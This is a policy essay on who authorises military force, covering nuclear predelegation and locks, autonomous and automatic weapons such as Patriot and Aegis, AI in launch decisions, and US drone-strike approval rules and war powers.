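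The public did not learn of the instructions until the 1980s, and the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided the first documentary proof. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson appear to have kept the instructions in force. By October 1968 a plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these provisions in 1976, but whether any remain in force is secret.

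Feaver and Geers think predelegation can support civilian control, because the president chooses the conditions and can make them as narrow as necessary. The alternatives look worse. Few of the congressional leaders and cabinet members in the line of presidential succession would be ready to manage a nuclear war. If command instead passed automatically down the military hierarchy, it might turn out, once radio links were restored, that several people each believed they were in charge.

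Predelegation is dangerous because a commander who can act alone when nobody else is reachable can also act alone at any other time. Crews have to accept the commander's order as genuine, so they cannot tell an unauthorised order from an authorised one. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that if the Russians were massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The conditions that Burr describes do not permit a strike on aircraft that have not yet attacked. Predelegation therefore depends on the judgement and honesty of a handful of people, though Eisenhower could at least choose and brief them personally.

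### Kennedy's locks

By the early 1960s thousands of American nuclear weapons were in Europe, some for use by allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, American officials worried that an ally might seize one or that "a psychotic" might try to fire one, and Kennedy halted further shipments until plans for locks were under way. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces would use. The locks became known as permissive action links.

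Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had explained the technology in a memorandum of 29 May. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. A crew could store, maintain and load the weapon, but it would not work until somebody entered a preset number. Older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which they needed to detonate. The arming plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would go into safes that destroyed their contents if anyone forced them open. Wiesner expected the full programme to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964.

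A lock separates possession from permission. Under civilian custody, a general who lacked permission also lacked the bomb. With a lock, the general can have the bomb beside the runway, and a higher headquarters can withhold the number until the president gives an order. Sending a number takes much less time than flying a core across the Atlantic. Much then depends on who holds the code, which Wiesner noted could be any level of command:

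| Who holds the code | If a crew tries to fire without orders | If the enemy cuts communications with Washington |
|---|---|---|
| A headquarters in Washington | The weapon stays locked | The weapon stays locked |
| The commander in Europe | The weapon stays locked unless the commander releases the code | The commander can release the code if links within Europe survive |
| The American officer guarding the weapon | That officer alone can prevent it | The unit can fire |

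The last row is close to the situation before the locks. Wiesner presented this as an advantage, since officials could release the codes to units in an emergency and restore the earlier readiness, but each release also restores the earlier danger. Predelegation creates the same problem, because a commander authorised to act alone needs the codes, and the lock then restrains only that commander's subordinates. Wiesner also conceded that the equipment could not fully protect a weapon captured by an organised group, which might find a way round the lock.

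Locks came first where presidents most feared seizure and unauthorised use. Kennedy's order did not cover the long-range missiles in the United States. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (U.S. Department of Defense, August 1963) deferred a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until officials had considered a feasibility study.

### How much carries over to autonomous weapons

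Militaries want autonomous weapons in large numbers for routine use, whereas nuclear weapons are scarce and governments hope never to use them. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon's request for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was rising from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. No president could edit the instructions for every unit that might use autonomous weapons, or have each unit's commander briefed in person.

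Large numbers also make "never" a much harder standard. Suppose each person with authority to activate a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. Seven people held nuclear predelegation at its widest, by Feaver and Geers's count, and among seven the chance of at least one misuse in a year would be

1 − 0.9999⁷ ≈ 0.07 per cent.

Among 5,000 company commanders it would be

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

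The rate is invented, and real misuses would not be independent. Still, a government that gives thousands of officers this authority should expect some of them to misuse it. It may reasonably accept some misuse, because one misdirected loitering munition might kill a dozen people, while a nuclear weapon might kill a million. It also matters less that each munition "always" works, since a navy can send another if the first fails to start.

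Feaver and Geers compared nuclear weapons with cyber weapons, which, like autonomous weapons, are fast and rarely catastrophic. They argue that lower stakes weaken the case for predelegation, because leaders have less reason to accept its risks when national survival does not depend on it. Lower stakes also weaken the case for reserving every decision for top leaders. The distinction they draw between defence and attack is more useful. They expect any advance authority over cyber weapons to be mainly defensive, and they think some automatic defence is unavoidable.

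Nuclear history supports that distinction. *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (National Security Archive, 2010) reports that American war plans included thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons. These are the closest nuclear parallel to a large stock of autonomous interceptors. Other documents from the Archive show that presidents were willing to allow almost automatic use against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. They delegated the decision to use even nuclear weapons most readily when the weapons were defensive and time was short.

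Nuclear predelegation was also meant for a president who was dead or out of reach, whereas the defence minister in the strait example can be reached. If the minister delegates activation anyway, it is because there are too many cases to handle or because the commander will handle them better, and each reason needs its own justification. Eisenhower's officials did, however, try to specify the triggering events, cap the force, require an immediate report and end the authority once contact resumed. A minister could put all four provisions into rules of engagement for loitering munitions.

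Locks carry over less well to autonomous weapons. In 1962 the code made a bomb usable, and a crew then took it to a target planners had chosen. If the ministry holds a code for the eight munitions in the strait and sends it at midnight, it has decided that they may fly. The code does not determine whether one of them attacks a launcher or a drilling rig at 3:40 a.m.

A ministry could tie the code to the munitions' settings. Each munition would start only with a file signed by the ministry that fixed the area, the permitted targets and the expiry time, and any change to the file would invalidate the signature. This would stop a commander from secretly moving the boundary to include the port, but the sensor could still mistake a rig for a launcher, and the enemy could still corrupt the munition's estimate of its own position. The always/never dilemma would also return on a smaller scale. If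 the launchers drove five kilometres beyond the boundary at one in the morning, the commander would need a new file, perhaps over a link that the enemy was jamming. Wiesner had warned that handling the codes could be very simple or very complex, depending on who held them and how many different codes there were. It would probably be complex for thousands of munitions with changing search areas.

### AI and the decision to launch

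Current policy on AI and nuclear weapons concerns whether a person makes the decision. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* describes this as the solution to civilian control of nuclear weapons, but a precarious one, because presidents may make concessions to military expertise.

In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire treated it as only a starting point, because AI could also be used in early-warning and command systems. If a president orders a launch because software reports incoming missiles, a human still makes the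 decision, but perhaps not in a very meaningful way. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon currently gives low priority to using AI in nuclear operations and is more interested in using it for planning and intelligence.

A month after Lima, Congress passed the defence act for 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, American policy is that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use, or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The section states a policy but contains no prohibition or penalty. Unlike the Geneva drafts, it specifies an office, the presidency. It does not address predelegation, and a general who launched under a president's advance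 instructions could plausibly claim to be executing the president's decision through a positive human action.

The Trump administration has kept this position. An American diplomat repeated the commitment to a "human in the loop" in October 2025, as did a senior defence official in February 2026. A Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would turn the policy into a ban, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports.

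Talks with China have moved beyond nuclear weapons. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the vaguer Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, without mentioning military decisions.

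The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority means little unless operational safeguards back such principles. Kennedy's locks were one such safeguard, because a weapon would not work without its code, whatever anyone had promised. The Shenzhen understanding has no comparable safeguard so far. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It is also unclear whether eight munitions searching a coast for one night would count as a major military action.

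## Automatic air and missile defence: the commander switches it on

American presidents have mostly kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, but they let officers decide when a warship or missile battery may fire automatically. Armed forces have had such weapons for more than forty years. In automatic mode they count as autonomous weapons, although a crew watches them and can interrupt them.

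### What the crew sets

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, as a last defence against missiles a mile or so away. The crew sets whether a person must approve firing. If not, the radar finds an approaching object, the computer compares the object's speed and course with preset limits, and the gun fires until the target breaks up or someone stops the gun. Phalanx does not identify what it is shooting at. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to find targets automatically, fired at a cloud of chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse radar. Several rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri, which had released the chaff.

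Aegis, in service on American warships since 1983, links a powerful radar to long-range missiles. Its crew writes rules in advance. A rule might cover any object that flies towards the ship below 100 metres at more than 250 metres per second and gives no friendly signal. For each rule, the crew chooses whether a match will raise an alert, prepare a missile for an operator's approval or launch one. The captain decides which rules to switch on, and can limit automatic fire to, for instance, low-flying missiles from one direction.

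Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, offers less choice. CSIS's *Patriot* describes a typical battery as a radar, a control station and several launchers, and counts 18 countries that operate the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on it for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that an operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, but the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The crew can influence what the computer does in automatic mode at only a few points.

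Patriot's engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept a Soviet nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft and objects are harder to identify.

### Who orders automatic mode

Civilians set the limits beforehand. The US defence secretary approves the standing rules of engagement, which define hostile acts and hostile intent and oblige commanders to defend their units. The secretary can also add stricter rules for a particular war. Within those limits, officers choose the mode. At sea, the captain decides. On land, a battery takes orders from its battalion headquarters, and Patriot units come under the operational control of the Air Force, whose commanders also set the weapons control status.

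Officers also decided how far to rely on Patriot's automatic mode in general. When the system entered service in 1984, crews had guidance not to use that mode. During the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control each step. The Army was very pleased with the results and made automatic mode its normal practice, while giving crews less training and assigning less experienced soldiers to them. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, to no effect. The Army had changed what its crews decided in battle, apparently without asking any civilian leader.

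### Two aircraft in eleven days

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both British airmen.

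The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The board thought the programmers should have used the known threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and saw little of the wider air picture. No one had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would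 probably have reclassified it.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but held that the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. Together, these findings shift the blame from the crew to the people who wrote their instructions.

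Commanders then tried to add a check before each shot by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, a Patriot operating under this arrangement shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which recorded the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards the battery. The reports reinforced each other, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The official summary did not explain the original mistake.

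In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18. The official version may describe the same order by its effect. If Hawley is right, an officer activated an autonomous weapon without meaning to, using a safeguard that commanders had added days earlier to prevent this kind of accident.

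### How far to trust the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the Army's training of crews to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor fit for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

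That ratio makes a rare error matter a great deal. Two mistaken firings in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which sounds like a very reliable system. But the crews fired on only nine real missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against their own side. In an attack with 500 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same error rate would produce

1,000 ÷ 20,500 ≈ 0.05

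mistaken engagements, or one in every twenty such attacks. A crew that trusted the computer would then nearly always be right. The real error rate would vary with the weather, the routes and the enemy's tactics, but the comparison shows why nobody can settle how far to trust the machine once and for all at the factory. It depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying for each hostile missile, which a headquarters usually knows better than a crew in a trailer.

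The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, and better information from other radars. It also wanted the encrypted IFF fixed, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to do so after it had performed badly in many exercises. Misidentification has continued since. Slayton reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) that the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024, and that friendly fire brought down three F-15s early in the 2026 war with Iran. Automatic firing may have played no part in those losses.

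Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. After the shootdowns, an Army general asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this. After the computer has been right for hours, they stop checking it, and when it goes wrong they need time to understand what is happening. An automated weapon with a badly trained crew is therefore in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

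Hawley argues that crews should learn from experience when to trust the system, and should train on difficult cases instead of the rote drills that the Army's inquiry criticised. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved soldiers on before they became proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes.

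The Air Force had reacted faster, by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, this largely took Patriot out of the war. The rule did no harm, since no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The decision to fire had moved up the chain of command but still rested with military officers.

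### When people decided: the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. They also misidentified it as an F-14 fighter, probably because one of them had picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner did not reply to several radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers approved the launch less than four minutes after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

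The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had trusted incorrect computer output, the crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data. Requiring a person to approve every shot would therefore not have been a reliable protection. An automatic system set to fire only at fast, descending aircraft might not have shot down the airliner, though one with looser criteria would have fired, as the captain did.

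### Where a civilian could have made a difference

A civilian decision could have affected these shootdowns at some of the five stages but not at others.

| Decision | Patriot, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Political authorisation | Only by not invading Iraq | Only by keeping warships out of the Gulf |
| Approval for service | Narrower criteria for hostile missiles, reliable IFF, longer training | Radios that receive airliners' conversations with controllers, clearer altitude displays |
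| Rules of engagement | Confirmation from a second source before firing at a suspected anti-radiation missile | A stricter test of hostile intent near an airline route |
| Activation | No automatic mode when missiles are few and friendly aircraft many | No effect, because the captain approved the launch |
| Engagement | No effect, with a minute or less to decide | Very little, with under four minutes and a misinformed crew |

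A minister who telephoned the Vincennes would have been told, wrongly, that an F-14 was descending. In Kuwait the crew had no time to call a minister, who would have had no more information than they did.

The rules of engagement were more promising. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that crews needed much more restrictive rules if they could not distinguish a missile from an aircraft. Requiring crews to confirm a target before firing would probably have saved the Tornado, since even a short wait might have been enough, but it would also have exposed them to any real anti-radiation missile. Choosing between those risks partly means deciding whose lives to put in danger, and elected leaders can reasonably decide that in advance. The same rule would not have saved the F/A-18,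 because that battery's screens showed a ballistic missile.

Civilians sometimes choose the less restrictive rule. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship did not fire in its own defence. The United States then revised its rules for the Gulf to make clear that captains need not wait for an attack before defending themselves. Will Rogers, captain of the USS Vincennes, was acting under those rules when his ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

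Civilian officials had their best chance to act when the system was being approved for service, because they had years to do so and the faults were already known. The IFF had failed in exercises, Patriot had made similar mistakes in tests, and one of the Army's investigators told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Officials could have made longer training, or criteria suited to each theatre, a condition of using automatic mode. They did require "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody ever defined it clearly. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders were satisfied if somebody was at the console. A civilian rule that can be met that way leaves officers to make nearly all the important decisions.

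### Drones and the risk of delay

By 2026 the Pentagon was trying to approve weapons for service faster. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons on 28 September, and the department published it on 2 October. These weapons include jammers as well as guns and missiles, and many are not autonomous. Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov. Under the memorandum, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim approval and complete the longer paperwork afterwards.

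Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. If an official has not replied within 30 days, the person who asked must notify the secretary's office. Reviewers must treat their own delays as operational risks too, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*.

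Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) shows that the corrections mostly concern which lawyers receive completed reviews. Officials must still record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

The existing rules on operational use are unchanged. The department's announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists among them the law on protecting certain American sites from drones. Those rules already gave commanders considerable freedom. In December 2025 Hegseth had signed a policy for bases in the United States. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* says it gives commanders on the ground "the discretion to defend our airspace".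 The civilian heads of the services designate which sites qualify for protection, but ExecutiveGov reports that they may delegate this to the services' senior officers. If they do, officers will choose both which sites to defend and when to act.

The 2026 memorandum is an exercise of civilian control, and Hegseth, the civilian in charge, wants speed. His office will learn from appeals where approvals get stuck. It will learn much less about approvals that officials granted too easily, since an official who refuses has to justify the decision in writing to a body whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use. Hegseth's concern is reasonable, because a drone can destroy an aircraft on the ground while officials argue over radio frequencies. But delay can also prevent losses, and it would probably have saved the Tornado in Kuwait.

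The services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This should save much unnecessary work, but it also makes the definition of "the same use" very important. Patriot's trouble began when engineers took Safeguard's logic, which was used at the edge of space, and applied it in crowded airspace. Similarly, a gun that testers cleared for a remote desert base might later defend one beside a busy airport. Officials would then have to decide whether the airport was a material change, and the memorandum would require them to count the delay as a risk.

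## American drone strikes: White House approval, delegation and the vote in Congress

Military commanders complained about slow approvals for drone strikes long before Hegseth told officials to treat delay as a risk. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons, but the changes in who approves their strikes are better documented than most other transfers of authority over force. Since 2013, three presidents have moved that authority up to the White House or back down towards commanders, and outside groups have counted the strikes and the dead.

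### Four sets of rules

Drone strikes went through an elaborate approval process under President Barack Obama even before he formalised it. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked classified study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Each strike needed the agreement of seven decision-makers, including the president, and any one of them could stop it.

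In May 2013 Obama issued the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. These applied outside "areas of active hostilities", a label for places such as Afghanistan where American forces were openly at war. An operating agency, in practice the Pentagon or the CIA, first drew up a plan stating its objectives, its legal basis, the aircraft it might use and how long the authority would last. Lawyers and senior officials from other departments reviewed the plan, and the president approved or rejected it.

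The agency could then nominate a person to kill. It wrote a profile, in which it had to disclose gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and the National Counterterrorism Center wrote a separate assessment. The deputy heads of the main departments judged whether the person posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. If the department heads agreed unanimously, the head of the nominating agency could approve the target after telling the president. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided. Agency heads could not delegate their power to approve targets, so a military nomination needed the defence secretary's own approval. Officers ran the operation, but except in extraordinary circumstances they could strike only with near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt.

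President Donald Trump replaced this procedure in 2017. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), an agency proposed "operating principles" for a single operation or a persistent campaign. These principles had to state the kinds of target, the expected pace of attacks and the "level of delegation for approval", meaning how senior the person approving a strike had to be. The president's approval was required for a campaign against a new group and in some other cases, which are redacted in the public version. Otherwise, officials from the departments could approve the principles. After the Biden administration released the document, Gulf News reported that commanders in the field could decide on any attack that fitted the principles.

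Trump also loosened the test for who could be targeted, requiring officials to consider only whether a group threatened Americans, rather than whether a particular person did, as Obama had required. He kept the requirement of near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but agencies could propose exceptions. Obama had required a first report within 48 hours of a strike, but Trump allowed it to wait until 14 days after the operation or campaign ended, or until the approval came up for renewal.

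President Joe Biden's 2022 rules, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, left more decisions to the president than Obama's had. The president approved each country plan and the name of every person an agency proposed to kill. An attack on anyone else needed a variance, which the president could grant in the country plan or case by case. Under Obama, the president could leave the decision on a name to the agency's head when the department heads all agreed, although a senior defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were carbon copies of Obama's. Biden's rules did not restrict self-defence, so a combatant command could usually approve a strike to protect American or partner forces without asking the White House.

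In February 2025 Hegseth met the leaders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to strike and reduced White House oversight. The text is secret, but officials described it anonymously to CBS News, and Hegseth confirmed the story by writing "Correct". It is unclear whether other commands received the same directive. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that military leaders had found Biden's White House too closely involved, and too slow when a target might soon move.

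| | 2013 (Obama) | 2017 (Trump) | 2022 (Biden) | 2025 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a target | Pentagon or CIA | Pentagon or CIA, by type of target | Pentagon or CIA, by name | Military commanders |
| Who approves it | Agency head if all departments agree, otherwise the president | Whoever the operating principles specify, including field commanders | The president | Commanders, with less White House oversight |
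| Certainty about the target | Near certainty that the target is present | Censored | Near certainty that the person belongs to an approved group | Secret |
| Certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt | Near certainty | Near certainty, with exceptions | Near certainty, with exceptions | Secret |

Biden's list of names would not work for autonomous weapons, because the weapon finds its own targets and nobody names them beforehand. The 2017 model would be easy to adapt. A government could approve operating principles that set the type of target, the area and the pace of attacks for loitering munitions, and the rank of the officer who activates them. Near certainty that no civilian would be hurt would be much harder to achieve. A drone crew can watch a house until the children leave, but an officer activating a munition would have to be nearly certain in advance about every strike it might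 make.

### Yemen and Somalia after 2017

In practice, Trump delegated decisions on strikes to the military before the new rules were ready. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, reports in *Eroding Transparency* (2020) that the administration labelled three Yemeni provinces areas of active hostilities within weeks of the inauguration. The military could then strike there on its own authority. In March 2017 Trump reportedly gave parts of Somalia the same label (The Intercept, 2020).

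| Year | American strikes and raids in Yemen | American strikes and raids in Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34 | 13 |
| 2017 | 133 | 38 |
| 2018 | 36 | 47 |
| 2019 | 21 | 63 |

These counts come from several trackers whose methods differ, so only the large changes are meaningful. The 2016 figure for Yemen is from the Council on Foreign Relations, as quoted in Middle East Eye's *US tripled number of air strikes on Yemen in 2017* (2017), which calls the strikes "bombs". The 2018 figure is from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Yemen*, and the other two Yemen figures are from Airwars. The Somali counts up to 2018 are from the think tank New America, as reported by Defense One (2019), and the 2019 count is from The Intercept. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* gives another Bureau count of 126 strikes in Yemen and 35 in Somalia during Trump's first year in office, which is close to the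 table.

The new label removed both the need for White House approval and the near-certainty standard, and in 2017 strikes nearly quadrupled in Yemen and nearly tripled in Somalia. The need for approval may have been holding commanders back, but because both rules were lifted together, the increase does not show which mattered more. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who headed American special operations forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the change led to air strikes the military would not have carried out before, which he attributed to a lower burden of proof about who could be a target.

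Delegation looks less decisive in light of the following years. By 2018 the 2017 rules covered both countries, yet strikes fell by almost three-quarters in Yemen and kept rising in Somalia. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, describes two separate American wars in Yemen under Trump, an aggressive one that lasted into early 2018 and a return to Obama-era norms from the middle of that year. Commanders who are allowed to strike more often do not have to, and the number of strikes depends on the enemy, the intelligence, the aircraft available and what their superiors want. Several of these factors also changed in 2017, when a new president wanted a harder campaign and, in October, American forces began attacking the Yemeni branch of Islamic State as well as al-Qaeda.

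Delegation explains even less about the number of civilians who died. Airwars estimates that American actions in Yemen killed between 86 and 154 civilians from January 2017 to October 2020. At least 20 of them, nearly a quarter of the minimum, died on 29 January 2017, when commandos raided the village of al-Ghayil. Trump had authorised the raid four days earlier, over a working dinner with the defence secretary and others, according to the Sana'a Center. Ground raids were no more than 3 per cent of American actions in Yemen in those years but caused at least 40 per cent of the minimum civilian toll, so the use of commandos explains much of it.

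Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars's totals for Somalia. Local sources alleged 134 to 174 civilian deaths from 276 American actions in Trump's first term, against 59 to 157 from 67 actions in ten years under George W. Bush and Obama. That is about 0.5 to 0.6 alleged civilian deaths per action under Trump, down from about 0.9 to 2.3. Weapons and local reporting also changed over those years, so the fall may have had nothing to do with who approved the strikes.

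The ranges for civilian deaths are wide because even basic facts are disputed. In March 2018 a drone hit a car in Yemen carrying six members of one family. The Intercept found that four of them had been fighting alongside units allied to the Saudi-led coalition, which the United States was supporting. The Associated Press reported that the six were travelling to a funeral and cited a local human rights office that considered them civilians. American officials dated the strike a day earlier and judged the allegation of civilian deaths not credible. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded between zero and six civilian deaths from the strike. For all of 2018 it counted 8 to 15 civilians killed by 36 strikes in Yemen, and its *Somalia* gives 2 to 11 killed by 45 strikes.

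As commanders gained authority, outsiders found it harder to check how they used it. In 2016 Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish a yearly summary of strikes and deaths outside areas of active hostilities. The relabelled Yemeni provinces probably fell outside that order. The government never published the summary for 2017, and Trump cancelled the requirement in March 2019. Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties. The Pentagon told Congress that it had no credible reports of any in Yemen in 2018, but Airwars judged that 11 American attacks there that year had probably killed or injured civilians. Senior officials told Airwars that Central Command, which ran the strikes, had no formal unit for assessing such claims in Yemen. In Feaver's terms, the government had given its agents more freedom while making misuse harder to detect.

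The 2025 directive changed who approves strikes and widened the range of targets at the same time, so the effect of delegation is hard to isolate. A cleaner test would change who approves strikes but keep the standard for striking the same.

### Sixty days and the meaning of "hostilities"

The four sets of rules divide authority within the executive branch, but the constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. After Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval must report this within 48 hours, and must end their involvement within 60 days of the report unless Congress authorises it. The president can take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it. The president therefore has to stop even if Congress does nothing. Germany's parliament must normally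 consent before armed forces deploy abroad, whereas under this law Congress decides after the fighting has started.

The law does not define "hostilities", which became important after Obama ordered air strikes in Libya in March 2011 without asking Congress. NATO soon took command, and the United States mainly provided refuelling and intelligence, along with some strikes by jets and armed drones. The campaign continued after the law's 60-day limit passed in May. In June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that it did not amount to hostilities under the law, because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. The House refused to authorise the campaign, which continued until October.

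FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, lists other ways presidents have tried to avoid the 60-day limit. They have treated attacks days apart on the same enemy as separate events, each with its own 60 days. They have also claimed that forces already in a region were never "introduced" into hostilities there.

The Trump administration took the Libya argument further. On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs from Venezuela. Trump notified Congress on 4 September, so the 60 days ended on 3 November. The Daily Herald reported that shortly before that deadline T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes could continue without congressional approval.

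A senior official argued in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* that the law, even at its broadest, covers only "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The strikes came largely from unmanned aircraft launched from ships, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. The official also cited legal opinions from the Reagan and Clinton administrations, according to Roll Call (2025).

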